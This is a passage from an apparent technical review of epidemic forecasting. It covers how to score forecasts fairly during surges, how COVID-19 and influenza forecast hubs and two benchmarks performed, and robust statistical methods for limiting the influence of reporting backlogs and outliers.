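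Real forecasts show the same effect. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US inflation and economic growth. When they scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter.

Giving extreme weeks more weight, instead of dropping the others, still rewards forecasters for overstating the probability of a peak. Suppose a forecaster believes the next count has a 90% chance of being 100 and a 10% chance of being 800. If the evaluator multiplies a proper score by the observed count, the forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the probability of 800 as 80 / (90 + 80), or 47%.

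*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts into groups by outcome also introduces a bias, even if the evaluator reports every group. The common practice of reporting results separately for the weeks before and after a peak, as Adiga and colleagues do, can introduce this bias. Nobody knows the date of the peak in advance, and a model that always forecasts growth has an advantage in the weeks before it.

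### Fair ways to score surges

A *threshold-weighted score* emphasises high counts but still includes every week. It is a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the WIS approximates:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (P(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

P(z) is the forecast probability that the count will be at most z. The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observed count y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The evaluator chooses the weight w(z) in advance, for example 1 when z is 400 or more and 0 when it is lower. The score remains proper because the weight does not depend on the observed count.

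The next table applies this score to the jumps that are backlogs nine times out of ten.

| Forecast | Score if 100 cases follow | Score if 800 follow | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 0 | 400 | 40 |
| 90% chance of 100, 10% of 800 | 4 | 324 | 36 |
| 800 for certain | 400 | 0 | 360 |

The honest forecast has the best expected score because the alarmist forecast is penalised for its false alarms. But the honest forecast scores only slightly better than one that ignores epidemics, and it scores worse than that forecast if the test period contains no epidemic. Lerch and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with 100 observations. With a very high threshold, the weighted scores tended to favour the forecast that gave extreme values too little probability. Overall, the weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary scores at identifying the better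 forecast.

Evaluators can also group weeks by what forecasters knew at the time. One group could contain every week in which the latest count was at least twice the previous one, whether or not an epidemic followed. Series A and series B would both belong to this group, and a model would have to do well on the two combined. Grouping by the forecast itself is also sound. If a model gave a 30% chance of more than 400 cases on 50 occasions, the count should have exceeded 400 on about 15 of them.

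A fair report of performance in surges would include the scores of such groups alongside the results for all weeks. It would give the WIS on both the ordinary and the logarithmic scale, relative to a stated baseline, and separate the penalties for overprediction and underprediction. It would also plot the scores over time, because an average cannot show whether a model was slightly wrong all season or badly wrong for two weeks. Delphi's early 2026 report on US influenza forecasts already does part of this. It plots the average WIS, the relative WIS and the WIS per capita week by week, together with the coverage of the 50% and 90% intervals. Coverage should also be plotted over time because a 90% interval that contains the observed value in nine weeks out of ten has exactly its nominal coverage, even if the week it misses is the only peak.

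A report on forecast error should state how many separate surges it covers. Forecasts for 50 states at four horizons produce 200 scores a week, but if one variant causes a wave in every state, those scores amount to far fewer than 200 independent tests. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common significance test for comparing two models has no widely accepted extension for forecasts that depend on one another across places.

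Finally, readers need to know which observations the evaluators removed. In the European data, Bosse and colleagues left out an average of 12 of the 92 weekly case counts per country, mostly because the hub had marked them as anomalies. Excluding them prevents a reporting backlog from counting against a model that forecast infections correctly. But if the hub marks a real surge as an anomaly, the evaluation loses the week that would have tested the models most. Publishing the list of excluded weeks, and the scores with and without them, would let readers check how much the models' ranking depends on the exclusions.

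## How forecasts have performed during surges

Forecast hubs archive every submission before anyone knows the outcome, so nobody can improve a forecast in hindsight. The US COVID-19 archive is large enough to compare forecast performance during growth, peaks and declines. Lopez and colleagues used it to evaluate 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead that 24 teams submitted between July 2020 and December 2021. About 97% of the forecasts were for single counties.

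### COVID-19 cases, 2020–21

At state level, only 7 of 22 models had a better relative weighted interval score (WIS) than the baseline, which repeats the latest count. At national level, 11 did. The models' prediction intervals were also too narrow. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of the observed values at any geographic scale, and the worst model's 95% intervals contained only 23%.

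The intervals failed most often when cases were changing quickly. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% as the winter 2020–21, Delta and Omicron waves grew. In November 2020, even the hub's ensemble missed the count one week ahead in more than half of the states and territories. CDC began publishing the ensemble's case forecasts in August 2020 and stopped in December 2021 because of these repeated failures. In the last set it published, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon, and the average WIS was the worst of the period.

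Lopez and colleagues classified the weeks in each state into epidemic phases using the effective reproduction number, Rₜ. A week counted as increasing if Rₜ had at least a 90% probability of being above 1, and as decreasing if it had at least a 90% probability of being below 1. Weeks between growth and decline were peaks, and weeks between decline and growth were low points. They used regression to compare the WIS across phases, adjusting for the forecast horizon and the number of cases because the WIS grows with case counts.

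Most teams' forecasts scored worst during growth and second worst during decline. The models generally predicted too few cases while incidence was rising and too many while it was falling. They were also late to predict growth. Lopez and colleagues classed a forecast as "increasing" if its whole 50% interval lay above the latest count, which means the model gave a rise at least a 75% chance. Such forecasts were most common for peak weeks, when growth was already ending. Most forecasts gave no clear direction.

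The baseline, which forecasts a flat line, beat most models in both the increasing and the decreasing phase, but only because its prediction intervals were wider. A model could forecast the direction correctly and still score worse than the baseline because its intervals for the size of the change were too narrow.

Lerch and colleagues showed that grouping weeks by what happened in them makes even perfect forecasts look too low, which accounts for part of the underprediction. Overall coverage avoids this problem because it includes every week, but it was also far too low.

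LNQ-ens1 was the best model on most measures. It combined three machine learning models, using weights its team set by hand each week. It was the only model whose 95% intervals reached at least 90% coverage at all geographic scales, and its coverage was close to 95% in every phase. But the team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its record includes only one of the three waves in which the other models failed.

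Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were more reliable than forecasts of cases. One reason, according to Lopez and colleagues, is that most death models used reported cases as an input, and cases rise before deaths do. Case forecasts had no comparable early signal in the standard surveillance data.

### The record without the outliers

Backlogs and other reporting artefacts could have caused some of these failures, since a model cannot forecast when an office will enter old cases. To test this, Lopez and colleagues flagged days using the same majority vote of three detection methods as in Delphi's Florida and New Jersey example. They removed every week that contained a flagged day and the week after it, then repeated the regression and got much the same results.

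The paper reports that 686 of 27,489 combinations of week and place, or about 3%, contained an outlier. However, 27,489 seems to count days, because the 51 places and 77 weeks in the analysis make only 3,927 combinations, and 27,489 is exactly seven times that. If so, anywhere between 2.5% and 17% of weeks could have contained an outlier. A share near 17% would make the check more thorough than the paper suggests, because the results stayed the same after many more weeks were removed.

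A second check removed the weeks whose counts the authorities later revised, about 17% of the total, and the results again barely changed. Together, the two checks are good evidence that real surges, not reporting artefacts, caused most of the poor scores. If backlogs had been the main cause, removing those weeks should have improved the scores during growth.

The checks are much less informative about the damage that artefacts do to a model's inputs. Suppose an office enters a backlog in week 11, and the models use the inflated count to forecast weeks 12 to 15. Removing weeks 11 and 12 from the evaluation removes the forecast for week 12, but those for weeks 13 to 15 remain. Any bias in the fitted parameters lasts even longer. To measure this damage, researchers would have to rerun the models on cleaned data, but a hub receives only the finished forecasts.

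CEID-Walk, a model in the archive, is a random walk much like the baseline, but it removes outliers first. It was not among the six models that beat the baseline at both state and national level, so removing outliers was not enough to make a simple model reliably better. The comparison is rough, because the two models may differ in other ways, such as the width of their intervals.

The detection methods are designed to detect sudden jumps, so they could miss slower changes in reporting, such as the spread of home tests, which Lopez and colleagues mention as a possible influence on forecast accuracy.

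### Influenza admissions, 2021–23

Influenza hospital admission counts are more stable than COVID-19 case counts, so they show more clearly how models handle real surges. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) report that 94% of revisions to state counts in the first season, and 83% in the second, changed them by fewer than 10 admissions. The main artefact arose when reporting became mandatory on 2 February 2022, which raised the recorded numbers, and the evaluation leaves out the first weeks after that date.

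In 2022, admissions rose late and peaked in spring. The next season started early, and weekly admissions climbed through October and November to 26,600 in early December. By the end of January they had fallen to 3,000.

| | February–July 2022 | 2022–23 season |
|---|---|---|
| Models that beat the baseline | 6 of 23 | 12 of 18 |
| Ensemble's rank | 2nd | 5th |
| Ensemble's average WIS | 13.9 | 51.7 |
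| Ensemble's relative WIS | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 95% coverage one week ahead, average | 89% | 86% |
| 95% coverage one week ahead, worst week | 75% | 29% |
| 95% coverage four weeks ahead, average | 83% | 78% |
| 95% coverage four weeks ahead, worst week | 62% | 15% |

The ensemble's average weighted interval score (WIS) almost quadrupled, but the ensemble did slightly better relative to the baseline. Most of the increase therefore reflects more patients and a season that was harder to forecast, rather than a worse ensemble.

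The ensemble's forecast intervals contained the count much less often during the 2022–23 surge than on average over the season. Its one-week intervals contained the count in at least 90% of places in about two-thirds of the season's weeks, but in only 29% of places in late November, shortly before the national peak. In the worst week for the four-week forecasts, the intervals contained the count in about 8 of 52 places. A hospital planner who relied on the season's average coverage of 78% would have greatly overestimated the forecasts' reliability in the weeks when beds were scarcest.

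Only one model kept the coverage of its 95% prediction intervals above 80% from October to January. It was based on human judgement and submitted too few forecasts to qualify for the full evaluation. One model in one season is weak evidence, but the result fits Chen and Liu's advice to combine statistical forecasts with human judgement when the latest values are unusual.

Models that forecast well in one season did not always do so in another. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, a mechanistic model, had a relative WIS of 1.02 in 2021–22, slightly worse than the baseline, but came first in 2022–23 with 0.61. CMU-TimeSeries, a statistical model, was the only one to beat the ensemble in both seasons. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, which covers a longer period, also found that no type of model consistently outperformed the others, but that ensembles did better overall.

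When Mathis and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the logarithms of the counts, the same five models still led in each season, but lower rankings could change considerably. The mechanistic model JHU_IDD-CovidSP had the worst relative WIS in 2022–23, at 1.88, yet on the logarithmic scale it scored 0.82, better than the baseline. A few forecasts that were far too high could produce this pattern, because the logarithm shrinks very large errors.

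Mathis and colleagues had expected the logarithmic scale to make more difference in a season with such a steep start. They suggest that the models may all have missed the initial rise, in which case none would have received the better score that this scale gives for recognizing a rise early.

### The 2025–26 season

More models took part in FluSight by 2025–26, but rapid changes remained difficult to forecast. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) reports that 34 teams submitted 53 models, 39 of which had enough forecasts to qualify for evaluation. The ensemble ranked 7th and was one of 12 models that consistently beat the baseline nationally, in all states, and in Washington, D.C.

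Admissions began to rise in mid-November 2025 and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. The ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals missed both the increase in late December and the fall in mid-January. COVID-19 forecasts had failed in the same two ways, predicting too few cases during rises and too many during declines. The 2025–26 season involved no new virus or lockdown, and CDC classified it as moderate.

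Shamsi announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (2026) that an AI model from Google came first. Its rank is an average over the whole season, so it doesn't show whether the model handled the two turns well. CDC reports that performance declined around rapid changes. A model with that weakness can still rank first if it loses less than its competitors in those weeks or gains enough in the others. The model's weekly WIS and coverage from mid-December to late January would show how it performed around the turns, which matters more to a hospital than its rank.

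CDC's August 2025 outlook forecast the combined burden of respiratory diseases months ahead. The overall peak fell within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not develop as experts had expected, according to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. Hospitals also need accurate forecasts for each disease, because influenza and RSV affect different age groups.

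*Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) covers up to eight models that forecast doctor visits and hospital admissions for acute respiratory infections. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and most models beat simple benchmarks, but many models predicted curves that were too flat and peaked too early. For severe infections, they forecast a decline from late January, but it actually began in mid-February. The US COVID-19 models made the opposite error, often forecasting further growth when cases were about to peak. A general correction that made every model predict an earlier peak would therefore have improved the US forecasts but made the German ones worse.

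The German season also had an artefact in the inputs. Because later reports revised all the indicators, the models first estimated the current numbers (nowcasts) and then forecast from those estimates. The Christmas break made some nowcasts too high in early January. A forecast that starts from such a nowcast begins at the wrong level, even if the count later used to score it is correct.

### A test in progress

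The 2026–27 US influenza season started unusually early, which is testing forecasting models again. In mid-September, visits for influenza reached 140.6 per 100,000 patients, about seven weeks earlier than in 2024 and 2025, according to Epic Research's *Influenza Season Is Here Early This Year* (2026). More testing alone cannot explain the increase, since test positivity was also more than twice as high as in the same week of either year. By mid-November, positivity had reached 11.3%, compared with less than 2% a year earlier, according to Rivers in *Outbreak Outlook* (2026).

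An early influenza season is hard to forecast with any model that has learned the usual timing of the rise from past seasons. The closest recent precedent is the 2022–23 season, when the coverage of the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts fell to 29%.

Flu activity was still increasing nationally at the end of November, according to CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026). Hospitals reported 13,682 admissions for the week ending 21 November. For the week ending 12 December, CDC forecast between 10,900 and 41,400 admissions, according to Xinhua's *美国本流感季感染病例已超460万例* (2026), a news report on the agency's data. Admissions could therefore fall by a fifth or triple within three weeks and still be within the forecast range, the top of which is close to last season's peak. A range this wide covers many possible surges but gives a hospital little help in deciding how many beds to prepare.

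### A benchmark of 10,799 outbreaks

Hub archives contain many forecasts but cover few surges. Collections of past outbreaks cover far more surges, but researchers can test models on them only in retrospect. IDOBE is the larger of two such benchmarks from 2026. Adiga and colleagues used it to compare 11 models on 10,799 outbreaks. They found that exponential smoothing performed best before the peak and a transformer performed best after it, but the overall ranking depended on the measure. The table shows five of the models, with all four horizons combined. The normalised WIS is the WIS divided by the observed count, and lower values are better in every column.

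| Model | Normalised WIS | Normalised squared error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 6.4 | 1.6 | 113% |
| Exponential smoothing | 5.7 | 1.3 | 76% |
| Simple neural network (MLP) | 3.4 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Transformer (TFT) | 3.3 | 1.4 | 61% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 4.9 | 1.6 | 75% |

Exponential smoothing ranked first of 11 models on squared error but ninth on the normalised weighted interval score (WIS). One likely reason is that dividing by the case count gives the most influence to weeks with few cases. The normalised WIS of exponential smoothing also worsened from 4.1 one week ahead to 7.4 four weeks ahead, while that of the simple neural network barely changed, from 3.4 to 3.5.

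The results before and after the peak also use the normalised WIS. Exponential smoothing led before the peak but finished ninth overall, so it must have done badly afterwards. It probably kept projecting growth beyond the peak, which helps only while growth lasts. A forecaster could not simply switch models at the peak, because the benchmark identifies the peak in hindsight.

IDOBE also leaves out much of the hardest period. The models need at least eight weekly counts before their first forecast. Adiga and colleagues add four weeks of earlier data to the start of each outbreak, so the first forecast comes when the outbreak is four weeks old. They also discard waves shorter than eight weeks, partly to avoid treating brief spikes as outbreaks. The benchmark therefore rarely tests forecasts made in a situation like week 11, when a forecaster has only a single high count.

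The neural networks may have had an unfair advantage, because they could train on examples of the same wave they were tested on, and no such examples exist in a new epidemic. Adiga and colleagues assigned the outbreaks to training, tuning and test sets at random. If a COVID-19 wave passed through all 50 states, about 30 of the 50 curves would be in the training data, and the networks would be tuned or tested on the rest. COVID-19 cases and hospital admissions also count as separate outbreaks, so a network could train on a state's cases and be tested on its admissions from the same wave.

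ARIMA and exponential smoothing did not benefit from this overlap because they used only the earlier weeks of the outbreak they were forecasting. This strengthens the evidence that exponential smoothing performed better before the peak, and weakens the evidence that the networks performed better elsewhere. Training the networks only on outbreaks that ended before the test outbreaks began would make the comparison fairer.

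The mix of diseases limits the results further. Polio, measles, scarlet fever, smallpox and diphtheria account for 71% of the outbreaks, mostly from early and mid-20th-century US records. All models did relatively badly on polio and smallpox and better on influenza, so an average over the whole collection may understate how well they forecast influenza today. The comparison also omits a last-value forecast, the baseline that hubs use, so it is unclear which of the 11 models would have beaten it.

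### Foundation models on 40 datasets

In EpiCastBench, the other benchmark, which includes foundation models, Panja and colleagues tested 15 models on 40 datasets, 21 of them on COVID-19 and 13 on mosquito-borne diseases (dengue, chikungunya or Zika). Two foundation models led clearly. In the short-term forecasts, Chronos-2 had an average rank of 2.0 and TimesFM 2.4, where 1 would mean first place on every dataset. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. The next best were KAN, a recent type of neural network, at 5.7 and random forests at 6.0.

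In the short-term forecasts by Panja and colleagues, a foundation model had the best MASE on 11 of the 13 mosquito-borne disease datasets. The exceptions were the monthly dengue counts from Brazil, where the tree-based model XGBoost was best, and from the Philippines, where KAN was. These results do not support the paper's statement that classical models better captured the irregular course of mosquito-borne diseases. For monthly data, "short-term" means up to six months, much longer than the horizons that hubs use.

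The benchmark provides little evidence about surges. It appears to score forecasts only at the end of each record, because the paper describes the forecast date as fixed, though it also mentions rolling windows. Twelve of the 21 COVID-19 datasets end in 2023 or 2024, after the largest waves. In the Czech data, which end in May 2024, Chronos-2 had a typical error of less than one case per region per day, which is plausible only if there were almost no cases.

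The benchmark's simplest model, the naive model, may not be the random walk that Panja and colleagues describe. Its typical error on the Czech data was 217 cases per region per day. A random walk repeats the last value, which could hardly miss by that much in so quiet a period, so the model probably forecast something closer to the long-run average. If so, the other models' large margin over it doesn't show that they would beat a hub's baseline.

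In EpiCastBench, all 15 models had a MASE above 21 on the Philippine dengue data, which means their errors were more than 21 times the average monthly change in the training data. The data may contain a large outbreak that none of the models anticipated, or a few provinces with almost no earlier dengue may have inflated the average. The foundation model Chronos-2 had its largest errors on this dataset and lost its usual advantage, with a MASE of 23.1 compared with 21.5 for KAN. EpiCastBench scores only point forecasts, so it cannot show whether any model's prediction intervals included such an outcome.

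The foundation models may have been pretrained on some of the test data. Panja and colleagues describe Chronos-2 as trained on synthetic series and TimesFM as trained on a mixture of real and synthetic ones. If Chronos-2 was trained only on synthetic series, it cannot have memorised these epidemics, and its results are more trustworthy than those of TimesFM. All 40 datasets come from public sources and end by mid-2024, so TimesFM's real-world training data could have included some of them, or the same waves in neighbouring countries. The paper describes the training data too briefly to rule this out.

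The other models were also at a disadvantage because Panja and colleagues left most of those models' settings at their defaults. They acknowledge that tuning could improve the results. A live hub avoids both problems, since every team can tune its own model and no model can train on counts that do not exist yet.

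## Methods that limit the influence of outliers

Forecasters can protect a model from backlogs and other reporting artefacts by limiting how much one extreme count can change it, but this also slows the model's response when the count is real.

### What robustness means

An estimate is robust if a few extreme or wrong observations change it only a little. Statisticians measure robustness in two ways. The *influence function* describes how far an additional observation of a given value shifts the estimate. (Strictly, it is the shift caused by adding a tiny share of observations with that value, divided by that share.) The *breakdown point* is the smallest share of corrupted observations that can shift the estimate arbitrarily far.

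The nine weekly counts used earlier, 96, 104, 99, 101, 400, 98, 103, 97 and 102, have a mean of 133 and a median of 101. If the 400 becomes 4,000, the mean rises to 533 and the median stays at 101. One wrong count can move the mean without limit, so the mean's breakdown point, the share of wrong values needed to do this, is practically zero in a long series. The median's breakdown point is about 50%, because five of the nine counts would have to be wrong to move it without limit.

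The median also lags behind real changes. If weekly counts jump from 100 to 400 and stay there, the median of the last nine weeks remains at 100 for four weeks and switches to 400 in the fifth.

### Correcting the counts

A forecaster who knows that a count contains a backlog can replace the count or move the late cases to the weeks they belong to. In series A, replacing the 400 with 100 removes 300 real cases from the record. Spreading those cases over the first ten weeks keeps the total and raises the count in each of those weeks to 130.

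The right correction depends on which count the forecast is meant to predict. If the agency publishes cases by report date, the next count will be about 100. If it publishes them by event date and late reporting continues, the final count will be about 130. Spreading the cases evenly is also only a guess unless the agency provides their dates.

Some errors affect several days. *Nonsmooth convex optimization to estimate the Covid-19 reproduction number space-time evolution* (2021) describes daily COVID-19 data in which some days are missing and negative counts are followed by catch-up counts over the next few days. Deleting only the negative counts would leave the catch-up counts in the series and make the total too high.

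Automatic correction usually involves fitting a model, replacing every value far from the model's forecast with that forecast, and fitting the model again. Cheng and colleagues, who trace this approach to a 1994 paper, found that it depends heavily on the threshold chosen for replacing a value. They also tested it on exchange rates, with random spikes in 30% of the training data. Replacing the spikes before the final training lowered the average error from 0.208 to 0.128, but a version that replaced them during training raised it to 0.333.

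Cleaning data that contain no errors can make forecasts worse. Gelper, Fried and Croux (2010), in *Robust Forecasting with Exponential and Holt–Winters Smoothing*, tested a common rule that fits a straight line to recent values and replaces any value more than two standard deviations from it. In simulated ARIMA series without outliers, this rule raised the mean squared forecast error from 1.58 to 4.25. The series did not follow straight lines, so the rule replaced correct values.

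### Logarithms

Taking logarithms shrinks large values more than small ones. If the current level is 100 and the new count is 400, exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.5 forecasts 250 using the original counts and 200 using their logarithms. Square roots, which shrink large values less than logarithms do, give a forecast of 225.

Low outliers have more effect on the logarithmic scale. If a holiday cuts the count from 100 to 10, the next forecast is 32 with logarithms and 55 without. With logarithms, a trend is also a percentage growth rate instead of a change in the number of cases. In the earlier example of smoothing with a trend, one jump to 400 led to a forecast of 550 cases for week 15, and the same calculation with logarithms gives 800.

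A log transform isn't strictly robust, because a large enough count can still push the forecast to any level. It suits data that grow by multiplication, and forecasters can combine it with the robust methods below.

### Bounded losses

The *Huber loss* equals half the squared error for small errors but limits the pull of large ones on the model's parameters:

ρ(e) = ½e² if |e| ≤ c

ρ(e) = c|e| − ½c² if |e| > c

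Beyond the threshold c, the loss grows linearly and an error's pull on the estimate stays at c. With c at 20 cases, an error of 500 pulls twice as hard as an error of 10, compared with fifty times as hard under squared error. *Robust Kalman filter for heavy-tailed process and measurement noises* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard threshold of 1.345 standard deviations. At this value, the estimate keeps 95% of its efficiency if the errors are normally distributed. A lower threshold gives more protection against outliers but makes less use of good data.

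The *biweight loss* goes further and becomes flat beyond its threshold, so extreme errors have no influence on the fit.

Both losses limit the effect of an unusual target but not that of an unusual input. In series A, the 400 is the target for week 11 and the input for week 12. A model in which high counts persist forecasts too high a count for week 12. The Huber loss limits that error, but the effect on the persistence parameter is the limited error multiplied by the input, which is still extreme.

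Forecasts with several percentiles often use the *quantile loss*. For a forecast q of the percentile τ, it is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

At τ = 0.5, the quantile loss is half the absolute error, and the median minimizes its expected value. If 30% of the training targets are far too high, the model learns roughly the 71st percentile of the correct values instead of the 50th, so the error is limited. The upper percentiles are much less robust. If backlogs inflate 3% of the targets, the 97.5th percentile falls among the inflated values, and the upper end of the 95% interval depends on how large the backlogs were.

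### Robust exponential smoothing

Gelper and colleagues limit each new count before applying the usual smoothing. If a count differs from its forecast by more than kσ, they replace it with the nearest value within that distance. Here σ is the typical size of recent forecast errors, and k is usually 2.

The method needs a robust σ, because otherwise one backlog would raise the limit and let itself through. Gelper and colleagues update σ after each forecast error r:

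σₜ² = 0.8 σₜ₋₁² + 0.2 σₜ₋₁² ρ(rₜ/σₜ₋₁)

The loss function ρ is the biweight, which cannot exceed 2.52, so a single error, however large, can raise σ by at most 14%. If σ is 20 and the error is 300, σ rises to about 23 and the limit to 46 cases. An older update rule that averages the absolute errors would raise σ to 91 and the limit to 182.

They also choose the smoothing weight by minimising a measure that gives large past errors little influence. To test the whole method, they simulated 1,000 series with a changing trend, fitted the models to 100 values of each and forecast the next. The table shows the mean squared error.

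| Outliers in the first 100 values | Ordinary method | Robust, older σ | Fully robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| 5%, in both directions | 7.00 | 2.65 | 2.10 |
| 5%, all upwards | 32.26 | 16.96 | 2.21 |

The robust σ matters most with upward outliers, the type most like reporting backlogs. On clean data, the full method raises squared error by about 6%. The simulation also confirms that outliers lower the ordinary method's smoothing weight. With upward outliers, its average weight fell from 0.36 to 0.14, while the robust method's barely changed, from 0.39 to 0.37.

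Gelper and colleagues also tested the methods on monthly sales of telephone extensions in Canada, which rose sharply for two months because of a price promotion. The mean squared error over the next five months was 2,423 for the ordinary method and 37 for the robust one. The extra sales were real, and the robust method did well because they did not last.

None of these tests used disease data, and none included a lasting jump. Gelper and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses accuracy after a level shift because it treats the first few values at the new level as outliers. They also did not develop prediction intervals for it.

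### The cost in series B

The two hypothetical series show the benefit and drawback of the limit. Suppose the smoothing weight is 0.5 and, for simplicity, the program limits each surprise to a fixed 40 cases. In week 11, the forecast is 100 and the count is 400. The program treats the count as 140, so its forecast for week 12 is 120, compared with 250 without the limit. The table gives the forecast minus the count.

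| Series | Method | Week 12 | Week 13 | Week 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (backlog) | Ordinary | +150 | +75 | +37.5 |
| A (backlog) | Limited | +20 | +10 | +5 |
| B (epidemic) | Ordinary | −550 | +125 | +362.5 |
| B (epidemic) | Limited | −680 | −260 | +60 |

For week 12, the limit lowers the error by 130 cases in series A and raises it by 130 in series B, so it reduces the expected absolute error only if a backlog is more likely than an epidemic. If nine out of ten such jumps are backlogs, the expected error falls from 190 to 86 cases. A hospital may still prefer the ordinary method, because being 680 patients short in an epidemic could be much worse than having spare beds after the nine backlogs.

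Averaging the error over the whole epidemic would hide this weakness. Across weeks 12 to 14 of series B, the limited method has a total absolute error of 1,000 and the ordinary method 1,037.5. The limited forecasts never rise above 160, so they miss the epidemic almost completely, but they also avoid being far too high once it ends.

A fixed limit works worst when the change is lasting. If counts stay at 400, the ordinary method's level rises above 360 after three weeks. With the fixed limit, the level rises by 20 a week and takes 13 weeks to reach 360. Updating σ, as Gelper and colleagues do, shortens this to eight weeks, because repeated large errors gradually raise the limit.

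### Robust Kalman filters

A *Kalman filter* estimates a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as the true level of incidence, from noisy measurements. It also tracks how uncertain the estimate is. Each week, it first projects the estimate forward and adds some uncertainty, then moves the estimate towards the new count by the fraction

K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the projected level, and R is the variance of the measurement noise. If the two are equal, K is 0.5, and the update is the same as exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.5.

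Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, make the filter robust by giving surprising measurements a larger noise variance. They divide R by a weight that depends on the surprise e:

W² = 1 / (1 + e²/c²)

With c at 40 and P equal to R, a count 300 cases above the forecast has a weight of 0.017 and raises the level by only 5 cases. The level rises most, by 14 cases, when the count is 57 above the forecast. Above 57, larger jumps change the forecast less, so the filter would respond more to a mild increase than to the start of an explosive epidemic.

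Another version gives a count a weight of 1 if it differs from the filter's level by less than a threshold, and 0 if it differs by more, so it ignores counts beyond the threshold completely. If counts moved permanently from 100 to 400, a filter with a level of 100 and a fixed threshold below 300 would reject every new count, and its level would stay at 100.

Duran-Martin and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily large outlier has a limited effect on their filter's estimate, and found that the filter matched or beat other robust filters with much less computation. They tested it on object tracking, simulated chaotic systems and neural networks that learn from a stream of data, but not on disease counts.

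A Kalman filter attributes the difference between an observed value and its prediction to two kinds of noise. *Measurement noise* affects only the recorded value, as a reporting backlog does, while *process noise* changes the underlying level, as a surge in infections does. Wang and colleagues' filter allows for extreme values in each separately, and it reduced the positioning error of a satellite navigation system by up to 22% compared with an ordinary Kalman filter. But at the latest observation, both kinds of noise produce the same difference, so the filter has to divide it between them according to variances set in advance.

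*Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers* (Ruckdeschel, Spangl and Pupashenko, 2012) presents separate filters for outliers that affect later values and for those that don't. A forecaster would have to choose one before knowing whether an unusual count will affect later counts.

### Models for counts

Many disease models assume that counts follow a *Poisson distribution*, whose variance equals its mean. If the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 10, so a count of 400 is 30 standard deviations above the mean. *Poisson Kalman filter for disease surveillance* (Ebeigbe, Berry and colleagues, 2020) adapts the Kalman filter to such counts and applies it to newborn infections in Africa. The filter suits count data, but the Poisson distribution gives extreme counts almost no probability.

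The *negative binomial distribution* has heavier tails. Its variance is μ + μ²/k, where μ is the mean and a smaller k means more variation. If the mean is 100 and k is 10, the standard deviation is 33, and a count of 400 is nine standard deviations above the mean. In *Detecting Outbreaks Using a Latent Field*, Bridgman, Safta and Ray (2024) concluded from COVID-19 data in New Mexico that an outbreak detector needs to smooth noisy low counts or assume one of these two distributions to avoid false alarms.

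Heavier tails don't automatically make the estimates robust. If a forecaster fits a negative binomial distribution to the nine counts above, the estimated mean is 133, the same as the ordinary average. The 400 widens the intervals but keeps its full influence on the mean. *Student's t-distribution*, which several robust filters use, has such heavy tails that an extreme value loses most of its influence on the estimated centre.

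Another approach gives the artefacts their own term in the model. *Nonsmooth convex optimization to estimate the Covid-19 reproduction number space-time evolution* combines the renewal equation with a separate outlier for each day, and estimates the outliers together with the reproduction number. A penalty on the outliers' total size keeps most of them at zero. The method uses real COVID-19 counts to estimate the reproduction number, not to forecast.

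The follow-up paper *Temporal evolution of the Covid19 pandemic reproduction number* (2022) points out a likely bias in this approach. To simplify the computation, the first version removes an outlier from the day it occurs but keeps it in the past counts used to predict later days. In series A, the predictions would still include new infections caused by the 400 cases of week 11. The 100 cases in week 12 would then look like a collapse in transmission, unless the program recorded a second outlier.

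### Robust training of neural networks

Forecasters can also train neural networks with the Huber or quantile loss. In a tutorial, Nixtla trains a network with a Huber version of the quantile loss on airline passenger numbers with artificial outliers, and reports better forecasts than from a network that assumes normal errors. Nixtla also suggests *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen inputs or internal values to zero during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. But if dropout removes inputs, the network may learn to rely less on the latest count and so respond later to a surge.

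*RobustTSF*, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, combines absolute-error training with a selection of training examples. They had found that outliers at the end of the input window do the most damage, so the method checks that position:

1. The program fits a smooth trend to the whole training series. The trend minimises the sum of its absolute distances from the data plus 0.3 times the sum of its absolute changes in slope.
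2. It cuts the series into training examples and measures how far the last input of each lies from the trend.
3. It drops the example if this distance exceeds 0.3 standard deviations, and trains the network on the rest.

The table shows the average absolute error on clean test data after Cheng and colleagues contaminated 30% of the training data. "Absolute" means training on absolute error without selecting examples.

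| Contamination | Electricity, absolute | Electricity, RobustTSF | Traffic, absolute | Traffic, RobustTSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted up | 0.206 | 0.183 | 0.231 | 0.203 |
| Set to the average | 0.225 | 0.194 | 0.295 | 0.243 |
| Random spikes | 0.210 | 0.177 | 0.233 | 0.202 |

Selecting examples reduced the error in every case, by 11% to 18%. But the electricity data contain 26,304 hourly values, far more than most disease records. When Cheng and colleagues used only 1% of the data, selection did not reduce the error, which was 0.913 with it and 0.901 without it. With 2%, selection lowered the error from 0.713 to 0.606. Ten years of weekly counts, about 520 values, are similar in size to these small samples, on which the networks forecast poorly with or without selection.

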